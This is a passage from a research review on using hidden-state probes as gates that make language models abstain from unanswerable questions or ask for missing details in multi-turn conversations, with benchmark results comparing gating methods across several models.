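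In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) found that a threshold can transfer well under more favourable conditions. They calculated unanswerability directions in Qwen2.5-7B for SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue. To apply a direction to another dataset, they reset the threshold to the median score of that dataset's questions, which requires no labels. Accuracy fell from 82.5% on the original datasets to 80.2% on the others. When asked directly whether the passage contained enough information, the model was right 71.3% of the time. They also trained a small set of additional weights to make the same judgement, but accuracy with these weights fell from 91.2% to 68.9% on new datasets.

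The median works as a threshold because exactly half of the questions in each dataset were unanswerable. If only 100 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the median would still flag 500, at least 400 of them wrongly. Anyone deploying the gate would need to estimate the share of unanswerable questions in advance, and that share could change over time.

Luo and colleagues also combined the gate with a small network that edits the hidden states to improve the model's answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions correctly answered or declined from 62.2% to 84.9% on RepLiQA, but only from 82.6% to 83.5% on SQuAD 2.0. They set each gate using data from the dataset it was tested on. The gains reflect better answers as well as better abstention.

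Editing the hidden states can also make the gate less accurate, because its direction was calculated from unedited states. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the edits lowered the direction's AUROC on SQuAD 2.0 from 0.836 to 0.782. Another small network, trained to reconstruct the original states, raised it to 0.811. A gate may therefore need adjusting after a change to the model, even one meant to improve its answers.

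### Noticing when a conversation becomes answerable

In a conversation, a request can be unanswerable at first and become answerable as the user adds details. To study this, Kamiński and colleagues built a benchmark of 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one piece at a time. The model must solve a school mathematics problem, write a short Python function or write a sentence from given data. In one example, it must calculate how much Maria raises if she bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each. The user's first message mentions only the 6 trays.

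The researchers listed the details necessary for each task and labelled a turn underspecified until the user had given all of them. In 21% of the conversations, the user had done so before their last message. Eight of the researchers checked the generated conversations and found that some lists included unnecessary details. After corrections and exclusions, 423 of the 504 conversations remained, with 1,661 labelled turns.

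Probes trained on single questions did badly on these conversations. In three of the four models, their AUROC at the middle and late layers was close to chance or well below it, between 0.20 and 0.55. Probes at the first one or two layers did better, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85, but this was partly due to wording. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probes indicated that the user had given enough information an average of 1.3 to 2.3 turns too early.

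Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached 0.925 to 0.935. But later turns are more likely to be answerable, and a score based only on how far through the conversation a turn came reached 0.934. To reduce the effect of position, the researchers compared turns with the same number, such as all the third turns. The probes then averaged 0.79 to 0.81, while a word classifier that saw only the user's messages reached 0.79.

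The hidden states therefore contain information about whether the user has said enough, but the probes do not clearly detect more than could be learned from the wording alone. This is not necessarily a problem for a working gate, since wording that reliably shows what is missing is useful. But a simple text classifier might do the same job without access to the hidden states.

### Asking at better moments without getting better results

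Kamiński and colleagues then used the probes trained on conversations as a gate that made the model ask a question whenever it fired. They tested each probe only on conversations outside its training data. Another language model chose which unrevealed detail answered the question, and a simulated user sent that detail word for word. If no detail answered it, the simulated user replied that there were no further details. A person checked 60 exchanges and judged 56 correct.

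In the muffin example, the gate gave Qwen3.5-9B's first turn a 99.5% probability of being underspecified, so the model asked how many muffins each tray held. After the user's reply, the probability was 79%, and the model asked for the price. The probability then fell to 35%, and the model answered $144 before the user had mentioned the donation. When the user mentioned it in the next message, the model corrected its answer to $108.

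The researchers compared the gate with ordinary replies and two methods that use no detector: a prompt to ask when unsure, and a recap of all the user's messages before the final answer. They also tested three reference gates. One used the true labels, one fired at random as often as the probe gate, and one kept asking until the user had revealed every scripted detail, whether or not it was necessary. The table shows the share of conversations that ended with the task completed correctly.

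| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 0.759 | 0.811 | 0.459 | 0.766 |
| Recap before the final answer | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Probe gate | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| True-label gate | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |
| Random gate | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.584 |
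| Gate that asks until all details are out | 0.820 | 0.719 | 0.754 | 0.915 |

The probe gate timed questions better than the random gate. Information was missing in 74% to 88% of the turns where it fired, compared with 55% to 58% for the random gate, and its success rate was 0.14 to 0.28 higher. Compared with ordinary replies, it did clearly better for Granite and Gemma, about the same for Ministral, and clearly worse for Qwen. It also did clearly worse than the recap for Qwen and Granite.

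More accurate detection would not have helped much. The true-label gate fired exactly when necessary information was missing, yet its success rate was at most 0.08 higher than the probe gate's, and no higher for Granite. The probe gate missed 10% to 32% of the underspecified turns, but the early answers that followed did little harm because the models usually revised them later, as in the muffin example. Conversations with an early answer ended correctly about as often as those without one.

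For Qwen, even the true-label gate did worse than ordinary replies. That gate never asks when the user has already said enough, so unnecessary questions can't explain this. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the remaining limit is mostly how models use a clarification. Poor questions may also contribute. With the probe gate, 62% to 77% of conversations, depending on the model, included at least one question that none of the unrevealed details could answer.

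This also helps explain why the cost-based threshold did not improve the results. Its formula assumes that asking for missing information solves the problem. With that threshold, success fell from 0.584 to 0.407 for Gemma and changed little for the other models.

The gate that kept asking until the user had revealed every detail did better than every other gate, including the true-label gate, in all four models. It could not work in practice because it requires knowing how many details the user has yet to reveal. But its advantage over the true-label gate suggests that asking only while necessary information is missing is not the best policy for these models, so a better rule for when to stop asking might help more than a better detector.

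Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, found a similar gap on questions about financial tables, without using a hidden-state probe. They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to decide whether to answer or ask for clarification. Before training, the models almost never asked about ambiguous questions; afterwards, they asked about 68% and 71% of them. But when they did ask about an ambiguous question, their final answers were right only 28% and 18% of the time. The simulated user gave the missing information only if the model's question matched the one in the dataset, so a wrong final answer could mean that the model asked the wrong question or that it failed to use the reply.
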